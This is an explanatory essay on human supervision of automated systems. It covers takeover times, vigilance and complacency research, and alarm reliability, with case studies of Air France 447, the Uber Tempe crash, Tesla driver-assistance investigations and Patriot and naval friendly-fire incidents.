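Zhang and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of 129 studies, covering 520 mean or median takeover times. They compared conditions within studies, looked for correlations across studies, and then combined both approaches in one statistical model. In all three analyses, drivers took over faster when the situation was more urgent, when the request came by sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Drivers were slower when they held a device or did a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

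The mean takeover time and its standard deviation were highly correlated, so a condition that slows the average driver tends to slow the slowest drivers even more. If phone use adds one second to the mean, adding one second to the time budget will not protect everyone.

Nearly all of these experiments took place in simulators, where a participant who has just had one takeover probably expects another. A driver on the road may go months without one, so her first real takeover is likely to be slower. Faster takeovers are also not always better. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, notes that drivers with longer time budgets generally take over more slowly but better.

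### Why people stop watching

Takeover experiments usually begin with an alert or an obvious danger. But if the automation fails without warning, the operator must already be watching. Norman Mackworth studied this problem in 1948, using a task that resembled watching a radar screen for rare signals. His participants detected fewer signals the longer they watched, even though they were instructed and motivated to do well. Psychologists call the ability to keep looking for rare events vigilance. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter, 2018) counts thousands of later reports on how hard vigilance is to maintain.

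Operators also check automation less when it appears to be working, a tendency known as complacency. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people perform a simulated flight task on a computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

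After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently in every condition, so boredom alone does not explain the result. People with several tasks seem to have moved their attention to the ones that needed it, which was sensible until the routine missed something. A real autopilot is also far more reliable than automation that fails often enough to study in a half-hour experiment, so complacency may well be worse in a cockpit.

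The finding is a warning to managers who give an operator extra duties because the automation has freed her time. A single unexpected problem can have the same effect. McDaniel cites a Lockheed L-1011 that descended into a Florida swamp while all three crew members were occupied with a defective warning light.

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight compared with other evidence. An operator may follow wrong advice, or assume that all is well because no alarm has sounded. The bias is closely related to complacency, in which a driver, for example, fails to look at the road, but it can also affect an operator who is paying attention. A driver may see something on the road and dismiss it because the car has not reacted.

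A designer can try to keep the operator involved by leaving her part of the task. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested this with 12 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots followed a flight path, watched five lights and four gauges, and attacked ground targets, each of which required a particular weapon. With full automation, the computer found and identified the target and released the weapon. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot released the weapon. The pilots did the other two tasks by hand throughout.

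Pilots who kept control of weapon release responded to the lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average, compared with 3.81 seconds under full automation. Hancock took this as support for leaving the release to pilots. But they followed the flight path more accurately under full automation, so the result depends on which task matters more. (The text and a graph agree that tracking was worst under manual control, but the printed averages, 1.19 for manual and 1.37 for automated trials, imply the opposite for a measure of error. One of them must be a mistake.)

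The experiment also provides little evidence about whether pilots would prevent a wrong shot. Each automated trial lasted six minutes, much less than the 20 minutes after which complacency appeared in the 1993 experiment. The computer chose a wrong weapon once per trial, and under full automation the pilots nearly always noticed, since they knew that someone would ask them how many targets it had correctly destroyed. The best reasons for leaving weapon release to a person are probably about responsibility, and a half-second result on an unrelated task can't show whether those reasons are right.

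### When most alarms are false

Alarms reduce the need for constant watching if operators believe them. Suppose a machine develops one fault per 1,000 hours, and its alarm detects 99 per cent of faults but sounds falsely once per 100 hours. In 100,000 hours, the alarm sounds correctly 99 times and falsely 1,000 times, so about 9 per cent of alarms (99 ÷ 1,099) are real.

| Faults detected | False alarms | Correct alarms in 100,000 hours | False alarms in 100,000 hours | Share that are real | Faults missed |
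|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | One per 100 hours | 99 | 1,000 | 9% | 1 |
| 100% | One per 100 hours | 100 | 1,000 | 9% | 0 |
| 99% | One per 1,000 hours | 99 | 100 | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | One per 1,000 hours | 90 | 100 | 47% | 10 |
| 99% | One per 10,000 hours | 99 | 10 | 91% | 1 |

Perfect detection hardly changes the share, because the false alarms come from the many hours in which nothing is wrong. Reducing false alarms helps far more, but with the same sensors this usually means making the alarm less sensitive, and the less sensitive alarm in the fourth row misses ten faults instead of one.

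An operator may act on more faults with a less sensitive alarm, even though it detects fewer. If a more sensitive alarm produces ten false alarms for every real one, and this leads her to ignore a third of all alarms, she acts on only 66 of 100 faults. With the less sensitive alarm, she could act on 90 if she took every alarm seriously. A designer who tests the alarms without the operator will miss this difference.

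The operator can also check an alarm against a second source, such as a gauge. If the gauge is right 95 per cent of the time, it will confirm about 94 of the 99 real alarms in the first row and 50 of the 1,000 false ones. About 65 per cent of the confirmed alarms are then real. This works only if the gauge isn't prone to the same errors as the alarm. On Lion Air Flight 610, several warnings came from the same faulty sensor, so they did not confirm one another.

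### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from the recorders, which a search team recovered from the seabed almost two years later.

Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the measured speeds stopped agreeing, the autopilot disconnected, and soon afterwards so did the autothrust. The flight controls also switched from normal law to a degraded mode called alternate law, in which the aircraft had no envelope protection against a stall and responded more sharply in roll. The copilot therefore took over an aircraft that handled differently, without a reliable airspeed reading.

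| Time (UTC) | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects at 35,000 feet | Copilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 2:10:51 | Stall warning begins to sound continuously | He applies full thrust and keeps the nose up |
| About 2:11:10 | Climb ends near 38,000 feet | |
| About 2:11:40 | Falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | Captain returns |
| 2:14:28 | Hits the sea | |

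The copilot was on the controls within a second or two, which is an excellent takeover by the measure used in most driving experiments, but everyone on board died. The crew noticed the first problem and said aloud that they had lost the speed readings. But they did not connect it with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which gives pilots a pitch angle and a thrust setting to hold while they work out what is wrong. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

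The airspeed indications were valid again within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling. It later became so slow that the computers rejected the measured speeds as invalid, which silenced the stall warning. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speed readings became valid and the warning restarted. A pilot could easily conclude from this that lowering the nose was making things worse.

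The BEA listed the copilot's inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall among the causes. It also found that neither copilot had practised manual flying or the airspeed procedure at high altitude. This lack of practice seems especially important because the copilot had to know what to do before he touched the stick. The aircraft had been flying steadily, and holding roughly the same pitch and thrust would probably have kept it safe until the probes cleared.

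McDaniel's rule that the machine should stay in a safe or neutral state until the pilot's first input would not have helped much here, because the copilot took over almost immediately. He needed something that was still useful after he took over, such as a display of the pitch and thrust that had worked a minute earlier.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing a self-driving Volvo in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over if necessary. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crossing. The NTSB investigated the crash.

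| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| Next 4 s | Repeatedly changes the classification | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Identifies the danger but delays its response | Looking down |
| About 1 s | | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and begins to slow the car | |
| 0.02 s | | Takes the steering wheel |

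The car was travelling at about 20 m/s, so it was roughly 110 m away when it first detected her. The software used an object's recent movement to predict its path, but it discarded this history every time it reclassified the object. It therefore did not recognise that she was walking into the car's lane. The software's designers had also not allowed for people walking across the road where there was no pedestrian crossing.

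Uber had built in the one-second delay to prevent unnecessary hard braking when the software falsely detected a danger. The delay gave the software time to check its calculation or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her until the second was over. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system working. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

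The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent about a third of the drive looking away from the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. It named her inattention as the probable cause. It also cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

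Uber had reduced the number of employees in each test car from two to one. A camera recorded the operator, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. The operator was responsible for watching the road, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But Uber had relied mainly on one person's vigilance to protect against mistakes by unfinished software, even though decades of research had shown that such vigilance was weak protection.

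### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system on the SAE scale, so the driver has to watch the road throughout. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021, after 11 crashes at scenes with emergency vehicles or warning signs. In June 2022 the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis. Krisher (2022), in *An investigation into 16 Tesla ‘Autopilot’ car crashes just got more serious*, describes this as the last stage before the agency decides whether to seek a recall or close the case.

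In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles because Autopilot's controls were insufficient to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The software update made visual alerts more prominent and allowed the car to suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged.

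When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it had identified 467 relevant crashes, 13 of them fatal. It had enough data on 109 crashes to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds (150 m at 30 m/s) in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. Attentive drivers in many of these crashes would therefore have had more time than most simulator participants needed. The figures don't show whether drivers crash more often with Autopilot than without it, because that comparison requires the distances driven each way in similar conditions.

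In the same month, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, citing crashes in cars that already had the update. Digital Trends' timeline, which runs to October 2026, lists no outcome for the inquiry.

The agency has also examined what Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which handles city streets as well but is still a level 2 system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. FSD relies on cameras and is supposed to detect when their view is too poor. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either did not detect the problem or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

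These crashes are harder to blame on the driver alone. A driver blinded by glare can guess that it affects the cameras too, but she doesn't know how much they still see. If the warning comes late, she has very little of the time budget left. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded this investigation, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, to an engineering analysis. A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations by cars using FSD.

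NHTSA wrote that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting of crashes. Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to the agency that Tesla had used misleading statistics to present FSD as far safer than human driving.

Two recent crashes also show that it can be unclear whether driver assistance was on. In June 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD on, but according to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed this from the car's data.

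Tesla also runs driverless taxis, whose failures cannot be blamed on an inattentive driver. NHTSA is considering a petition about alleged speeding by these taxis near schools, but UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026) notes that this is not yet a formal investigation.

### Comparing the remedies

Designers and employers can help the operator with her task, change the task, or take it away. The table shows where each remedy seems most useful.

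| Remedy | Stage it helps most | Layer it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Noticing | Manipulator | Attention does not guarantee understanding |
| Staged handover | Understanding, deciding | Goal-based | Needs advance warning |
| Practice at manual control | Acting | Manipulator | Cannot cover unforeseen faults |
| Automation that adapts to the operator | Noticing | Manipulator | Adds changes of mode |
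| Removing the supervisory role | All four | Rule-based and goal-based | The machine must handle its own failures |

**Driver monitoring** detects signs that a driver is not paying attention. Older systems mostly measured whether she was touching or turning the steering wheel, which a driver can do while looking at her phone. Cabrall and colleagues timed the warnings in videos by Tesla owners from 2016 and 2017. The first beeps came about 15 seconds after the first visual warning, and the car switched on its hazard lights after 37 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car travels 450 m in 15 seconds and 1.1 km in 37 seconds.

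Tesla now monitors drivers mainly with a camera that follows the face and eyes. Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, the camera does not work in poor light or if sunglasses hide the eyes. A better monitor could keep driving assistance from running for long while the driver sleeps. It helps most with manipulator functions such as lane keeping, because a driver who looks up can see that the car is drifting. It helps less with rule-based functions, because a driver who is watching the road may still be mistaken about which mode the car is in. With a goal-based function, the driver may watch the car make a turn without knowing whether the turn is a mistake.

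**A staged handover** returns the task to the operator in steps. A car could warn the driver a minute before a motorway exit, wait for her to look at the road, show her the surrounding traffic, and then return the steering. McDaniel's rules include displaying the time remaining whenever it matters. Staged handovers suit goal-based functions because a planner can often determine in advance where its operating domain ends. They can also help when a manipulator function is slowly approaching its limit, but an emergency brake acts too late to allow stages. The car also needs a safe response in case the driver never completes the first step.

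**Practice at manual control** preserves the skills that Bainbridge expected automation to erode. It helps most in the manipulator layer, where the operator has to hold a speed, height or heading herself. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster after an earlier takeover, which is encouraging, but in an experiment the second takeover often comes soon after the first and may closely resemble it. Flight 447 suggests that pilots should practise with degraded controls and missing instruments, since ordinary hand-flying did not prepare its crew for those conditions.

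Practice at steering and braking is not enough to prepare a driver for unfamiliar situations at the higher layers of automation. *Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019) uses driving-test requirements, traffic rules and advanced courses to count what a new driver needs at each SAE level. From level 0 to level 2, skills fell from 128 to 114 and rules from 254 to 250, but knowledge-based behaviours, which drivers need in unfamiliar situations, rose from 65 to 81. The exact numbers mean little, because the counts treat trivial and vital items equally and part of the scheme rests on the researchers' own inferences, but the direction of the changes is plausible.

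**Adaptive automation** changes how much the machine does according to the situation or the operator's state. The simplest version occasionally gives a task back to the operator to keep her involved. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as an established way to prevent complacency and offers a computer model of why it works. Adaptive automation is most practical for manipulator functions, which a person can take over for a few minutes and then hand back. But the operator may lose track of the mode each time it changes, so adaptive automation could add to the problems in the rule-based layer.

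A more ambitious version estimates the operator's state and responds to it. If a driver looks away early enough, a quiet alert may suffice, but if she doesn't respond, the car has to brake. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) presents a method for checking such a design before anyone builds it. The method simulates a driver's attention and decisions, reduces the simulation to a small set of states, and treats the interaction as a game between driver and automation. A program then looks for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the modelled driver does. If there is none, engineers must refine the model or give the automation other actions.

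The guarantee covers only behaviour that the driver model includes. A real driver may, for instance, learn to ignore the quiet alert because she knows the car will brake. Hajnorouzi and colleagues tried the method on a simplified driving scenario with a simulated driver, and had not yet applied their full procedure for correcting the model.

**Removing the supervisory role** avoids asking a person to watch automation for long periods. Fewer than about 5 per cent of the studies Cabrall and colleagues surveyed recommended this, while around 70 per cent recommended supporting the driver's thinking. The difference may reflect what human factors researchers study more than what works. Cabrall and colleagues also describe an on-road study in which Victoria Banks and others filmed people using Autopilot, saw signs of complacency and over-trust, and suggested keeping only two roles, in which the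 person either drives or does not.

Automatic emergency braking already works this way for its one brief task, because nobody expects the driver to approve the braking. For a whole journey, the manufacturer can either leave the driver in control of the steering or the speed, so that she has to keep driving, or build a car that reaches a safe stop by itself after a failure. The second option is much harder, and remote staff may still have to help the car afterwards. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its automation would have to keep flying and land despite whatever had failed, including the airspeed probes.

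## The Patriot air defence system, layer by layer

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, where the crew watch tracks on their screens. A track is the system's record of one object's position and movement. Several batteries report to a battalion command centre. The Army introduced Patriot in 1984 as a defence against aircraft, but since the 1991 Gulf War it has used the system mainly against tactical ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

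### What the battery does and what the crew does

The manipulator functions are tracking and steering. The radar keeps following an object by predicting its next position, measuring the actual one and correcting the prediction. An interceptor in flight steers towards its target in a similar loop. Patriot's own guidance equations are not public, but many missiles use a law called proportional navigation:

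*a* = *N* × *V* × *ω*

Here *a* is the missile's sideways acceleration, *V* is the closing speed, *ω* is how fast the direction to the target is turning, and *N* is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. Two ships on straight courses will collide if the distance between them is shrinking and the bearing from one to the other stays constant. The missile therefore steers so that the direction to its target stops turning. If *N* is 4, the closing speed is 1,500 m/s and the direction turns by 0.01 radians (about half a degree) a second, the missile accelerates sideways at 60 m/s², roughly six times gravity. This loop works the same way whether the target is an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft.

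Patriot's rule-based functions classify tracks and recommend or start engagements. The system classifies a track by its flight profile and other characteristics, including its response to IFF ("identification friend or foe"). The battery sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft should reply. A track that meets the criteria gets a label such as "tactical ballistic missile" or "anti-radiation missile", which homes in on radar signals.

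The goal-based layer contains the decisions about what to defend, which threats the battery may fire at and which mode it should use. People make most of these decisions, and the system's rules then apply them. In 2003, for example, Patriot units destroyed nine Iraqi missiles but did not fire at another six because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The system calculated where each missile would land, but commanders had chosen which areas to defend. Computers do some of the planning too. Hawley and colleagues describe an earlier Army system, Missile Minder, that recommended which unit should fire at which threat, and Patriot's designers built decision-making logic into the weapon.

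| Function | Layer | Crew's task in semi-automatic mode | Crew's task in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects, guiding missiles | Manipulator | Monitor the equipment, abort a missile in flight if necessary | The same |
| Classifying tracks | Rule-based | Check the label before authorising a launch | Check the label in time to stop a launch |
| Starting an engagement | Rule-based | Authorise it, or the system will not fire | Halt it, or the system will fire |
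| Deciding what to defend and under which restrictions | Goal-based | Apply the commander's orders to each track | Make sure the settings match the orders before a track appears |

The two modes correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Hawley and colleagues describe the switch to automatic mode as "trading" control, Sheridan's term for handing a task over completely. In "shared" control, the person and the computer each handle part of the task at the same time. A crew that trades control has to decide when to take it back, which is hard if everything looks normal until the launch.

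John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) reports that one of the contractor's engineers told him the logic of the automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an early 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little at that altitude could be confused with a warhead, and the tolerance for risk in a nuclear war was very high. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. The Army's original guidance was not to use the automatic mode, but ballistic missiles in the 1991 war left too little time for anything else. Hawley believes the apparent success of that war made the Army complacent.

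### Rasmussen's types of behaviour in air defence

Hawley and colleagues used Rasmussen's distinction between skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behaviour to divide the work between crew and computer. They gave the computer most of the skill-based tasks, which involve direct sensing and movement. They wanted any skill-based task left to the operator, such as entering a command, to be as simple as a mouse click. Knowledge-based tasks, such as making sense of an unfamiliar situation, stay with people "by definition". They divided the rule-based tasks between crew and computer, and switching modes changes that division while the system is running.

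They also proposed a different kind of computer help for each type of behaviour. An operator needs a demonstration for a skilled task, a view of the rule for a rule-based task, and a tool for working out an answer for a knowledge-based task. Help with rules might have been the most useful kind in 2003, because a crew that could see which criteria a track had met, and how narrowly, would have had some reason to question its label.

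This division leaves operators the work that requires the slowest thinking, although they have very little time. Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, had already written that engagements were too short for operators to manage without computer support. He also warned, as Bainbridge had, that automation could erode their awareness and skills. Reserving difficult cases for people helps only if they have the time and information to think about them.

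In 2005, Hawley and colleagues quoted Parasuraman and Victor Riley's 1997 statement that automation of decision-making, planning and creative thinking "remains rare". This is no longer true of computers in general. AI systems now write software, make plans and solve unfamiliar mathematical problems. In *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024), van Paassen, Landman and colleagues still argued that designers needed to consider only the skill- and rule-based aspects of current automation, because AI was not really aware of its context or goals. That was reasonable for the aircraft systems they discussed, but it is too sweeping for AI in general. No one has yet shown that a machine can do such reasoning reliably in an air battle, where mistakes kill people.

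Their example is the two 737 MAX crashes. On both flights, the angle-of-attack sensor indicated a stall from the start, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. A person who saw that signal and knew how aircraft fly would conclude that the sensor was wrong. Engineers can turn such an insight into a rule, as Boeing later did for MCAS, but only once they have thought of it. Knowledge-based reasoning also needs information, and in 2003 the Patriot crews lacked some of the most important information.

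### The RAF Tornado

At 2:48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. A Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards the battery. The crew sent an IFF signal and got no reply. They fired a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

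The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles available around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

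| Evidence | What the crew had |
|---|---|
| The system's label | Anti-radiation missile, heading towards them |
| Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF | No reply |
| Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used | No codes loaded in the battery's equipment |
| The wider picture of the airspace | Only by radio, through a neighbouring battery |
| A change in the track's flight path | Available only if they waited |

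The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may also explain the missing Mode 1 codes. The inquiry counted their absence as a contributory factor, but the codes might not have saved the Tornado. The inquiry thought the aircraft's IFF had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning, and found no firm evidence that the IFF had answered any signal during the mission. If the power failure disabled both modes, the codes would have made no difference.

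The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the track had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated. It attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF's longer list of causes is more useful to a designer. A target that doesn't reply may be an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter, and a rule that treats both as hostile will sometimes cause a friendly aircraft to be hit.

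The goal-based layer offered no protection either. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, and outside missile defence it could fire only in self-defence against anti-radiation missiles. Once the software labelled the Tornado a missile, the restriction on shooting at aircraft no longer protected it. A restriction set by people may therefore depend on the machine's classification, and anyone who writes such a restriction needs to know how often that classification is wrong.

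### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had units keep the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This added the check, but because the system was still in automatic mode, returning a launcher to "ready" could cause it to fire.

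On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to their aircraft carrier. Patriot missiles shot down one of them and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command's summary of its investigation, described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs in several ways from Hawley's account.

| Question | Central Command's summary | Hawley's account |
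|---|---|---|
| What was the "missile"? | The F/A-18, which the operators misidentified | A false track caused by radar interference |
| What did the command centre order? | The launch of two missiles | "Bring your launchers to ready" |
| What happened to the personnel? | No disciplinary action | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order |

In Hawley's version, the officer only wanted to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that uses its own seeker as it approaches the target. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18. If this account is right, the manipulator function worked as designed, but it was responding to a false target generated by the rule-based layer.

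Hawley's account explains how people who meant to wait could have launched a missile, and his team had read documents from the inquiries. But he wrote it 14 years later to support a broader argument about automation. Central Command published its summary much sooner, but the summary did not explain why the operators mistook an aircraft for a missile. The two accounts of discipline could both be true, since commanders may have rejected the board's recommendation.

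According to the summary, two batteries and the command centre each believed they had detected the same missile, and this agreement made them increasingly confident. Suppose each battery produces a false track in one case in 100. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in one case in 10,000. If a shared cause, such as interference between the radars, produced every error, both would be wrong in one case in 100. A crew that hears "We see it too" needs to know whether the second battery could be making the same mistake.

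False tracks also appeared on other occasions. The AI Incident Database reproduces a press account in which a witness, Riggs, describes everyone in a command post staring at the screens when a technician from Raytheon, which makes Patriot, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that some false tracks caused no harm because someone with better information arrived in time.

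### Training and design

The inquiries criticised training more than individual crew members. The RAF found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but on generic threats, with little attention to false alarms or threats specific to Iraq. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot's control officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had faded.

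The Army's own board criticised an emphasis on "rote drills". Hawley and colleagues explain that crews learned facts about air defence in the classroom and then practised pressing the right buttons in a simulator, but had much less practice using the facts to decide what to do. A crew trained this way can carry out an engagement quickly but still be poor at judging whether to engage.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to design the system around its users, traces the problem back to development, training and staffing. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully correct this in later software, and crew training did not cover it. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, because they largely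 did what the Army had taught them.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three shortfalls: unreliable Mode 4 IFF, poor exchange of information between air defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. The board counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 flights per engagement.

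The two aircraft lost amount to one mistaken engagement for every 20,500 flights, but US Patriot units had only 11 engagements in total, so 18 per cent of them were against friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired ten times as many missiles at the defended areas and nothing else had changed, the share would have been 2 in 92, or about 2 per cent. The same automation can therefore look more or less dependable depending on how many missiles the enemy fires.

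Van Paassen and colleagues distinguish between closed and open systems. A lift is relatively closed, because it moves in an empty shaft and stops only at known floors. Street traffic is open, because almost anything can enter it. They accept full automation when the stakes are low, or when the setting is closed enough and the machine reliable enough to make the risk acceptable. Safeguard's mission was much more closed than Patriot's in 2003. This difference is a reason to restrict automatic mode to times and places where no friendly aircraft can be, for example by giving returning aircraft a protected corridor, as the board recommended.

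The board wanted operators to have more control, but it also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none did any damage. More human control would also bring a risk. Hawley acknowledges that crews who distrust the automation and intervene too much could be overwhelmed when many missiles arrive at once.

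After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since crews facing a ballistic missile often have no time to ask. The Army later added more oversight of launch decisions and taught crews how to question a classification. But by 2017, the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, crews still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and similar incidents still occurred in tests that did not follow the script. Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

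Patriot has seen far more combat since then. Ukraine has used it since 2023, and the first Ukrainian crews trained in Oklahoma for about ten weeks. They had already worked with other air defence systems, so the short course does not show that they were poorly prepared. Public reports on these batteries mostly cover what they shot down. The reports seldom include which mode the crew used, and they do not include how often crews rejected the system's classifications, so they are weak evidence about whether the Army has solved the problems of 2003.

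### When the machine was right

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship used Aegis, a system that combines radar tracking, displays and missile control. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the system's recordings with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian IFF code, but members of the crew had reported that it was descending towards the ship and sending a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

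The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had less than four minutes between hearing of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted the crew's reading of the data. The large screens showed the aircraft's position but not whether it was climbing, so someone had to compare successive altitude figures on a small display.

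The Patriot crews trusted a wrong classification, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had correct data but believed something else. Advising operators to trust the machine less would have been reasonable in Kuwait, but it might have made matters worse on the Vincennes. Both crews needed a quick way to check a conclusion against the measurements behind it. On the Vincennes, an arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing might have been enough.

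A more recent naval case had elements of both. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that both aviators ejected safely. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the data network linking the ships and aircraft had been dropping out, and the IFF displays had several faults, including out-of-date information. The sailors on duty did not clearly understand which identification functions were working. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that Houthi forces had attacked with drones and missiles earlier than the ship's crew expected, which increased their stress. An operator who does not know that IFF is unreliable may take a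 missing reply as evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

### Four classes of failure

Van Paassen and colleagues sort automation failures by how they arise, in classes modelled partly on Rasmussen's types of behaviour. A broken sensor, for example, resembles a slip in a skilled action, and a badly designed function resembles the mistake of applying the wrong rule.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example from van Paassen and colleagues | Example from air defence |
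|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | A part, power supply or data link fails | A failed sensor or motor | The Tornado's IFF |
| Design | The machine works as built, but its designers misjudged the goal or the situation | A cockpit door that opened by itself when cabin pressure fell and blocked the lavatory door | Overly broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles |
| Coordination | The operator cannot properly see, understand or control what the machine is doing | A car that brakes for no reason, with no quick way to override it | Launchers that fired when an officer wanted them ready |
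| Systemic | Several functions, or the functions and their surroundings, interact badly | An autothrottle that cut power while the autopilot held the flight path, until the aircraft stalled | Batteries that strengthened each other's false belief |

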